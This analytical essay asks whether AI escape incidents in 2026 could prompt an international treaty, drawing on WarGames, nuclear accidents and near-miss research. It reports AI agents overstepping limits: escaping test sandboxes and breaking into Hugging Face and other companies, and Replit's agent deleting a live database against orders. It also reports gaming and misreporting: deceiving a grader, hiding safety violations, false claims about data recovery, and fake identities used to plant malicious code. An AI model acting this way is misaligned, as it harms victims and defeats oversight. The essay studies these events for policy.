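*WarGames*, released in June 1983, is the strongest case of a science-fiction film prompting a government to act. In the film, a teenager dials into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Kaplan calls the first White House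 directive to discuss what later became known as cyber warfare.

Both hypotheses fit what happened at the meeting. The film gave Reagan a clear picture of a danger that few politicians had thought about. But some of the legislators suppressed smiles or raised their eyebrows, partly because he had recently proposed shooting down missiles with lasers. Vessey's answer gave officials a better reason to take the danger seriously. He had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew how people broke into such systems.

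The film was also unusually accurate. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could move freely through a shared network. Ware had helped design NORAD's software, and he told them that officers sometimes left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. Reagan was in effect hearing an expert's warning when he watched the film.

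It is harder to say how much the film caused, because American officials had been working on the underlying problem for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) describes a 1976 presidential directive that ordered a plan, with the NSA's help, to protect private microwave links from interception. President Carter's administration followed it with a telecommunications directive in 1977. The CIA's files contain an early draft of NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), together with a CIA routing slip of 7 September 1983 that describes the work as a revision of the 1977 directive. The NSA had written the draft, and a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a working group that first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after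 Reagan asked his question.

The slip doesn't mention the film, but a note between officials about a draft would have no particular reason to. It singles out the inclusion of computers as a significant change to the scope of the old policy. One would expect this change if Reagan's question had mattered, but the NSA might have wanted it anyway, since the draft gave the agency a larger role.

Other events added to the pressure for a federal policy on computer security. In the summer of 1983, the press covered the 414s, a group of young hackers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. In April 1984, a House subcommittee recommended that the government revise its guidance on protecting sensitive information, according to 1985 testimony by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The White House's final text, *National Policy on Telecommunications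 and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), justifies the policy by citing the threat from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals.

*WarGames* most likely led the president to ask about a problem his specialists already understood, and so brought NSDD-145 forward and widened it to computers. The government would probably have revised its 1977 policy eventually without the film. Because a trigger need only bring an agreement forward, the film can reasonably be called the trigger for NSDD-145. But NSDD-145 was a president's order to his own government and, unlike a treaty, needed no other state's consent.

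The effect on high-level politics did not last either. NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing computers well beyond the military, and members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role at home. In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which took away much of the NSA's new role. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the dispute was more about who should protect computers than whether they needed protection. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics until real intrusions revived it about a dozen years after the directive, by which time senior officials had forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

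*WarGames* had a more lasting effect on criminal law. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that congressional committees watched clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and that someone there described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the Camp David screening, denies that films changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which he says Reagan had formed long before.

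In the same oral history, David Kirby, who studies scientists' work for Hollywood, describes a similar effect with asteroids. Scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit the Earth, wanted to reduce what he calls the "giggle factor", and he believes the public took the danger more seriously afterwards. Astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, so here too a real event contributed to the effect.

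### False and inflated stories

Science-fiction films are presented as fiction, so they can't mislead people the way a false news report can. Before 2026, reports of AI running out of control had turned out to be wrong at least twice, so anyone who remembered the corrections had some reason to doubt later reports.

In June 2017 Facebook researchers published work on chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers rewarded the chatbots for getting a good deal but not for using readable English, so when two of them practised on each other their sentences decayed into repetitive strings of words. The researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the chatbots using English. Some weeks later newspapers in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented a secret language, and some implied that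 the engineers had panicked. One of the researchers publicly called this coverage irresponsible.

The second story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force. At a conference in London in May 2023, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator stopped it from attacking, the drone killed the operator, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The conference organisers reported that the simulation had taken place, and news media around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, although he still considered the outcome plausible.

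Each story reflected a real problem. The Facebook researchers had seen a system drift because their reward omitted something they wanted, and Hamilton's drone illustrates how a system that pursues a score may treat human supervision as an obstacle. OpenAI's agents did something related in 2026 when they spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist. But a reader who learned in 2023 that no drone had attacked anyone might reasonably have expected the next such story to be exaggerated too.

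In June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Some people took this to mean that it had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quotes the cyber analyst Shoshanna Cox, who replied that Mythos would have had to drive itself to the agency's headquarters and "then find parking", because the classified systems have no connection to outside networks.

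These stories may have made the reports of July 2026 less credible, but they could also have made them more credible. Corrections often reach fewer people than the original story. Someone who saw the headline about the drone and missed the retraction may have believed in 2026 that AI had already attacked people, and so found the news about Hugging Face easy to accept. That person would believe a true report partly for a false reason, and might stop believing it after learning the truth about the drone.

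### How people received the reports of 2026

The scepticism of July 2026 was mostly about who was to blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that saying a model "went rogue" lets a company avoid saying that it botched its own experiment. He called it "very good storytelling" and thought it worked because journalists on deadline repeat a press release's framing. Straight Arrow found that framing in headlines at CNBC, which said the models broke out of their training environment, and at ABC7, which said OpenAI's technology acted on its own. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, observed that the story made both OpenAI and Hugging Face look good. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could present itself as a champion of open, collaborative safety.

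Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He said the real story was that the company had weakened its models' safeguards, run them in badly isolated environments and not watched them closely enough to shut them down.

These critics have a point about the word "rogue", which leaves out people's choices, such as OpenAI's instruction to its models to pursue advanced ways of breaking into software. But the agents' instructions covered the test's target programs, which did not include Hugging Face. Hutchins's account also supports the first premise more than it weakens it, because agents that nobody is watching are outside human control, whoever is to blame. A person can think OpenAI reckless and its press release self-serving and still accept the premise.

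Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which counts against any stronger charge that OpenAI invented or inflated the episode for publicity. The later findings about warnings OpenAI had missed also count against it, because they reflected poorly on the company.

Another response was to accept that the event happened but play it down. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild*, an explainer for general readers, responds to headlines suggesting a robot rebellion by saying that the reality is "much less apocalyptic". Its main correction, that a rogue AI need not be conscious, is sound. It compares the agents to a navigation app that would send a car across a playground because nobody told it to avoid one. But it also says readers "can sleep easy", partly because such incidents usually happen inside controlled test environments, even though the agents that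 prompted the headlines had left theirs. This fits a mild form of the dismissal hypothesis. The article accepts the report, but in correcting the science-fiction imagery it also minimizes the escape, which is the most important part.

At a conference held during the UN General Assembly in September, experts who wanted governments to act said that loss of control was "not a hypothetical science-fiction scenario", according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in El Cronista. They cited the Hugging Face break-in and security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system, which independent researchers had found before the technology companies did. Denying the link to science fiction reminds listeners of science-fiction films, but Young and Carpenter's result with the order of questions suggests that the reminder has little effect on most people.

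Overstatement is a bigger risk. Two of the speakers, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, both non-profits, said that models had already shown capabilities including deception and self-replication. No one has confirmed that an AI copied itself in any of the year's well-documented episodes. A listener could easily mistake a claim about what models can do for a claim about what they did that summer. If experts don't distinguish the two, they give sceptics another story to correct.

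### Whether logs and outside investigators overcame disbelief

The false stories of 2017 and 2023 were discredited when the people closest to them explained what had happened, while the story of July 2026 withstood scrutiny and became more detailed. In OpenAI's transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their task. This is the best available evidence that the agents acted without instructions. A victim's server logs can prove that a break-in took place, but only the instructions and transcripts, which OpenAI held, can show what the attacker's operator had asked for.

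Two members of Congress acted before this evidence was available. In the week of OpenAI's admission, they introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, Straight Arrow reported. Introducing a bill takes little effort, but by October the UN's scientific panel had treated the break-in as established and American agencies had published their guidance on such incidents. The first premise seems to hold for officials in Washington and at the UN.

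It is less clear whether the logs persuaded the wider public. Few people read technical reports, so most of those who believe the story believe it because they trust a journalist, an expert or an official who vouches for it. The critics quoted in July had mostly accepted the break-in before Hugging Face's detailed timeline and the August reports came out, so the logs can't have convinced them.

Officials of other governments may be the hardest people to convince when a treaty is at stake. The detailed evidence on the July break-in came from two American companies and from American researchers working under an agreement with one of them. An official in Beijing could accept that Hugging Face was broken into and still wonder whether an American company had described a hacking operation as an accident. That suspicion would be much stronger if the victim were a Chinese company. Reagan believed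 Vessey's answer because it came from someone in his own government who knew how such intrusions worked. A foreign leader would probably want an answer from his own specialists, who would need access to the developer's transcripts to give one.

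## Whether containment reassures or alarms

Officials whose own specialists have confirmed the Hugging Face break-in may still decide there is little to worry about, since people stopped the agents and nobody died. The second premise of the trigger argument is that such an episode alarms people anyway. Alarm here means expecting something worse to follow unless somebody acts, which is stronger than unease.

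Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that the breach was serious, that its immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. All three statements are reasonable, and they can reassure or alarm readers depending on which one they focus on.

### The argument for reassurance

The argument for staying calm has three steps.

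1. Agents escaped, but people stopped them before they did serious harm.
2. Whatever stopped them would also stop the next escape.
3. A danger that people can reliably stop needs better routine management, so alarm is out of proportion.

Some episodes of 2026 fit this argument well. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that staff running the UK AI Security Institute's test detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. One agent had created fake identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the project's maintainer, who was outside the institute, refused it. The article calls this unauthorised activity followed by containment, far from an irreversible loss of control.

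The July break-in fits less well because people stopped only some of the agents. Many halted at once on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest.

The claim that the same means would work next time is harder still to defend. They worked once, against agents from one summer, and some of the agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October looked for ways round the blocks. The same opinion article proposes a stricter standard, under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires". OpenAI would probably have failed this standard, because it took 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped.

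The third step can also fail. Flying is very safe, yet states still regulate it through binding agreements. An official who was not alarmed by an AI episode could likewise favour a treaty as routine regulation, but the episode would hardly be the trigger for it.

### The argument for alarm

The opposing argument starts from the same facts.

1. The measures meant to keep the agents in their sandboxes failed.
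2. Those measures did not end the attack either. An outsider did, perhaps with the help of luck.
3. The next escape may involve more capable agents and a victim that notices less.
4. That escape could do far more harm.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that the one that failed in July was never truly sealed, because it was connected to the package store. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often keep critical computers physically cut off from the internet. On this view, the July failure was unsurprising and provides little evidence about strong barriers. But OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated". If a leading developer mistook a weak barrier for a strong one, officials have some reason to doubt what other developers say about theirs.

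The role of luck is also debatable. Victims often catch intruders, and a defence with several layers can still work when one layer fails. Hugging Face had built its monitoring to catch intruders. An official would still want to know how many other organisations have equally good monitoring.

The claims about the next escape are forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if nobody can contain one at this level. He assumes that agents will improve faster than the means of containing them. That assumption may be wrong, because defenders use AI too, and a language model helped Hugging Face connect the alerts.

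However, the case for reassurance needs more evidence than the case for alarm. One escape shows that a sandbox can fail, but stopping it doesn't show that people will stop every escape. A 10 per cent chance of disaster can also reasonably alarm someone, whereas staying calm requires confidence that the chance is very small.

### How much a successful stop should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how two people can learn of the same episode and revise their views in opposite directions. Suppose both begin by thinking there is a 70 per cent chance that developers' safeguards are robust and a 30 per cent chance that they are fragile. The chance of an escape in a given period is 5 per cent with robust safeguards and 50 per cent with fragile ones. If an escape happens, people contain it 95 per cent of the time with robust safeguards and 60 per cent of the time with fragile ones.

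Agents then escape and people contain them. One observer takes both facts into account. The chance that the safeguards are robust and that agents escape and are contained is 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.033. The corresponding chance for fragile safeguards is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.090. The two chances add up to about 0.123, so this observer now thinks the safeguards are about 73 per cent likely to be fragile (0.090 ÷ 0.123).

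The other observer considers only the containment. The two products are now 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665, and 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.180. This observer's estimated probability that the safeguards are fragile falls from 30 to about 21 per cent.

Successful containment is still good news. An observer who heard only of the escape would put the chance that safeguards are fragile at 81 per cent, and learning that people contained it lowers that to 73. The drop is small because containment is about 1.6 times as likely with robust safeguards as with fragile ones, while an escape is ten times as likely with fragile ones. The calm observer forgets that containment was needed only because the agents escaped.

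If a similar episode follows, and the two are independent, the observers drift further apart:

| What the observer takes into account | Chance that safeguards are fragile, after one episode | After two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The escape only | 81% | 98% |
| The escape and the containment | 73% | 94% |
| The containment only | 21% | 15% |

So a series of contained episodes won't necessarily lead observers to agree, because calm observers can count each one as another success and worried observers can count it as another escape.

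The result depends heavily on how often agents would escape robust safeguards. If that chance were 30 per cent, the observer who counts both facts would end at 31 per cent, almost where they began. Someone could defend a figure like that for the July test, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with their usual restraints removed, and even a good barrier may fail under so many attempts. That is a reasonable basis for staying calm that still takes the escape into account.

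It also matters who stopped the system. If the victim locked it out, that is evidence about the victim's defences, so an observer judging the developer's safeguards should give it little weight and stay close to 81 per cent.

### What near misses do to people's judgement

Much of the psychological research on close calls suggests that many people respond like the calm observer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance averted the failure. Participants judged the manager largely by the outcome, rating the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one and both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

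In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants failure data and then told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew of the near misses chose the riskier course more often.

This could be sensible, because a vehicle that has survived several storms may be sturdier than its makers thought. Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fully account for the results. Participants felt safer after hearing of near misses, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An official could likewise feel less urgency about an AI disaster after a contained episode while still giving it the same odds.

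Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from feeling safer after a near miss. In a hurricane study, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss, as did members of the public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011). Outside the laboratory, residents of flood-prone areas in Florida also became less worried about flooding after Hurricane Dorian threatened the state in 2019 but did not make landfall there.

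Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that how people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) took more. The pattern held across levels of expertise and in three settings: evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

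Without prompting, most people seem to choose the comforting interpretation. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, concludes from this research that people are "much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming". It compares safety precautions to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away. Someone who has never had a serious accident sees no elephants and assumes the snapping is pointless.

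Organisations can develop the same habit over years. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth something similar after the July break-in, saying that it felt like a big warning shot to outsiders but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

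These findings count against the second premise, but they apply only partly to an AI escape. People in the hurricane studies already knew that hurricanes exist and roughly what they do, so they learned little from a storm that turned away. Many people who read about the Hugging Face incident had never heard of AI agents attacking a company without instructions. For them, the report was evidence both that such an attack can happen and that people could stop it.

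Tinsley and colleagues defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, not last-minute rescues. If some accident stopped the agents' coordinators on 12 July, that part of the episode qualifies. Hugging Face's lockout the next day looks more like a rescue, which might reassure people more than luck does because it shows that someone competent was watching.

Cui, Rosoff and John (2018) came closer to this question in *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*. They gave 773 people one of 18 versions of a story in which a reactor lost coolant but disaster was averted. The versions differed in the cause (a software failure, a terrorist cyberattack or an earthquake), in what halted the accident (a fail-safe design, an individual expert or a coincidence), and in whether the risk of a future radiation leak was certain or uncertain afterwards.

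Cui and colleagues emphasise the effects of an accident's cause and of remaining uncertainty, rather than of what halted it. People felt worse, saw more risk and were keener to keep away when the cause was external, such as an earthquake, than when it was internal, such as a software failure. Continuing uncertainty had similar effects. A rogue AI is an internal software failure for its developer but an external attack for its victim, so the same episode may worry the victim's country more than the developer's. The finding on uncertainty suggests that an unexplained ending, like that of 12 July, may keep people worried longer than a well-understood repair would.

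### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two reactor accidents let us compare a mostly contained event with an uncontained one. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The thick building around the reactor kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. Nobody died of radiation, and people living nearby received, on average, less extra radiation than a chest X-ray gives.

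Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. The near miss alarmed almost nobody. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned his colleagues that the next such event could be worse, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

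The accident at Three Mile Island alarmed many people, although the containment building held and the physical harm was slight. The state governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. In polls by CBS News and The New York Times, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in July 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979. Other things happened between those polls, including the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, 12 days before the accident. The accident's effect on the industry is also easy to exaggerate. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations in the United States between 1960 and 2010 came before it.

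The alarm led to changes, mostly within the United States. A presidential commission criticised the plant's operator and the regulator. The regulator tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the American industry set up its own inspection body before the year ended. The international response was voluntary guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985.

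Chernobyl led to a treaty in five months. The reactor had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, and it exploded and burned for days. About 30 people died within a few months, and the Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 that year. The two accidents differed in several other ways, so comparing them doesn't show that the lack of containment led to the treaty.

Chernobyl's fallout landed on other countries, whereas Three Mile Island's effects stayed almost entirely inside the United States. The Soviet government also kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and it admitted the accident only that evening. Other governments therefore had a specific grievance that a duty to notify would address. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had his own reasons to repair his country's reputation, and in May he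 publicly called for an international early warning system. The negotiators could draw on the IAEA guidelines. The resulting Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report accidents that may send dangerous radioactivity across a border, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build safer reactors.

Two accidents can't show which of these differences mattered most. The comparison still helps assess the second premise, because Three Mile Island alarmed people despite its containment. But other governments seem to have had no reason to think they needed a rule binding the United States. The accident also helped produce the guidelines that negotiators later used after Chernobyl. A contained AI episode might similarly shape a later treaty without triggering it.

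### The UN panel's brief and the response to July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the July break-in on 21 September 2026. Its main finding was that containing this incident is "no assurance" that humans can reliably control AI agents even today, and still less that they will be able to as agents become harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do.

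The panel gave two interpretations of the episode. In what it called the default one, people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did so. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that the three conditions researchers had long named for a loss of control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

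This amounts to telling governments to treat what happened in July as a near-disaster. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Its point about containment undermines the argument for staying calm, but it is not evidence that the next attempt at containment would fail. The panel also relied largely on accounts by the two companies and on the outside investigation at OpenAI, so it adds a judgement more than new facts.

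News organisations reported that judgement well beyond the United States. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, repeated the finding that stopping the incident gives no assurance, but left out the panel's statement that it was not predicting a severe loss of control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, strongly supported the brief the same day, dpa-AFX reported, and 22 countries adopted their declaration on human control of AI.

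Some American officials reacted before the full evidence came out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These are modest steps, but officials who considered the matter closed would have had little reason to take them. The UK AI Security Institute was also more worried by its own July test than its quick response might suggest. Anadolu quotes it as saying it had never seen risks around autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

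Other people were not alarmed, though seldom because the agents had been stopped. Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told Anadolu that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. Hindustan Times reported that Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, objected to AI companies that warn of catastrophe while seeking relief from liability. A government arguing over who should pay for damage caused by AI may have less time to consider what the episode revealed.

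Opinion polls could show whether the break-in alarmed the wider public, but Americans were already uneasy before it. In June 2025, 50 per cent told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The share who were mainly concerned had been 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The biggest rise, to 52 per cent in 2023, came after the release of ChatGPT and without any known escape. The share then stayed almost level. In another 2025 survey, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

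It is unclear how much the events of July 2026 changed these figures. A good test would ask comparable samples Pew's question just before and just after the break-in became public. An autumn poll would be harder to interpret because, as The Indian Express noted, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had by then called for slower development, and their warnings may have worried people more than the episode did. General concern may also be the wrong thing to measure. Most Americans already favoured safety rules, so an episode can matter politically by making AI more urgent to them than prices or health care, even if few change their minds about AI.

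### What partial damage adds

The July break-in falls between an episode that people stopped in time and one that they did not, since its victim lost credentials and private code but recovered. Some experimental evidence suggests that even limited damage changes how people respond. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about a hurricane threat and, in some cases, about an earlier near miss. Those who heard of a near miss without bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard of no near miss. A near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this calming effect. People who escape without visible damage feel more hopeful in general, which partly explains why they take fewer precautions.

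The earlier calculation gives the same result. Suppose that 10 per cent of contained escapes do real but limited damage where safeguards are robust, and 50 per cent do so where they are fragile. Learning of such damage raises the worried observer's estimate of the probability that safeguards are fragile from 73 to 93 per cent, and the calm observer's from 21 to about 58 per cent. The calm observer's estimate rises more because the damage is the first bad news this observer has taken into account. Partial damage may therefore be most persuasive to people whom a harmless escape would not worry.

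Identifiable victims may add to this. Most people outside the industry had never heard of Hugging Face, and nobody had to picture a patient whose operation had been cancelled. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave more than twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics on millions of hungry people. A larger replication in 2023 did not find the effect, so it would be unwise to expect a single sympathetic victim to transform the politics of AI.

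Harm lets officials compare an incident with other problems, and it can trigger legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reported that they apply only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, said that because the threshold is so high, only "the most grievous incidents" will reach the authorities. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the July break-in. Such thresholds write the reassuring interpretation of near misses into law, because companies need not disclose escapes that did little harm, even if others could learn from them.

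Harm abroad probably adds the most to pressure for a treaty. If a foreign company's AI agents damage a country's hospital or bank, that country's government has grounds to complain and voters who expect it to. The danger also comes from outside, which worried people more in the reactor experiment. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, support for nuclear energy fell more in countries nearer the plant, while polls in Britain recorded only a small and temporary shift. For an AI agent, nearness would depend less on geography than on whose computers it entered. In the July episode, those computers belonged mainly to two American companies, so most other governments could treat it as foreign news.

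## Whether developers can present an episode as a fixable bug

An official who finds an episode alarming may still drop the subject if the developer explains what went wrong and announces a fix. The third premise of the trigger argument is that nobody succeeds in ending the discussion this way. Several developers tried in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published the most about their own cases, both ended up with less reassuring explanations than they began with.

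### The parts of a bug explanation

A developer can be right about an episode's immediate cause and how to fix it, but still be wrong to treat the case as closed, because the same agents may find another way to escape control.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people treat a hardship as a political problem once they believe that human action causes it and could change it. She sorted causes by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. Storms and machines that run amok both count as accidents. If somebody acts on purpose but causes harm through carelessness or an unforeseen side effect, the cause is inadvertent. Stone also pointed out that each account makes particular people responsible for fixing the problem.

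In her scheme, saying that an AI "went rogue" risks making the episode look like an accident of nature for which nobody is responsible. Saying "we left a connection open" presents the cause as inadvertent and the repair as a job for the developer's engineers. In either case, governments have little to negotiate about. If the cause is the way the whole industry trains its agents, it is still inadvertent, but no single company can fix it.

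Robert Entman, a communication scholar, wrote in *Framing* (1993) that people frame an event by making some parts of it more noticeable, and so promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A bug explanation can supply all four. The problem is an open connection, the cause is somebody's wrong setting, the moral judgement is that the company made an honest mistake and admitted it, and the remedy is a patch. All of this may be true, but a reader could still fail to ask why the agent broke into a stranger's computers once the connection was open.

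### Bing, Replit and Grok

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine Bing for some users. The chatbot insulted and threatened several of them, and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, which also tended to copy the user's tone. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five turns, and within days began to relax the limit.

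Users could always close the window, so this was not a loss-of-control episode. The limit made strange conversations rarer but did not address whatever in the model had produced them.

Replit, which sells a software-writing agent, had a clearer case for presenting an episode as a fixable bug in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the agent, had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". Within days, the company began to separate the database an agent works on from the live one. Masad's explanation focused on the missing barrier, which Replit could build, and did not address why an agent would ignore a plain instruction.

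In the same month Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI removed the code.

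This was the third such explanation from xAI in six months. In February a senior employee had blamed a colleague for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May the company had blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Each explanation may have been accurate, but together they suggest a larger fault in how xAI controlled changes to Grok's instructions, which undoing one change could not fix. The July posts did xAI little harm in Washington, where the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million six days later, on 14 July, though officials had presumably agreed the terms earlier.

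### "Misconfigured" tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic gave a much fuller account of its three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic said it had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had left the connection open, so the models took real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It promised better monitoring and stricter checks on contractors, and it contrasted its models, which had used an open connection, with OpenAI's, which had broken out through an unknown flaw.

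Meta followed in the first week of August. Its explanation, reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), was again a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta added that its model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". By then, a company could make its own break-in sound less remarkable by pointing to earlier ones. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in a radio interview, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

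Google had three cases of its own in May and said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Its Gemini model was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one run it guessed a password, and in two others it used login details it had found in public repositories. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's view that this was not misalignment, because the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google also thought the incidents did not call for public disclosure because they had done no harm, and a developer that does not disclose an incident does not have to persuade the public that it was a bug.

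ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement: "All known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago." This presents the episode as a bug that has been fixed. But Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told reporters that the events showed "the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Her comment suggests that the open connection was only part of the problem, since otherwise the model's training would hardly matter.

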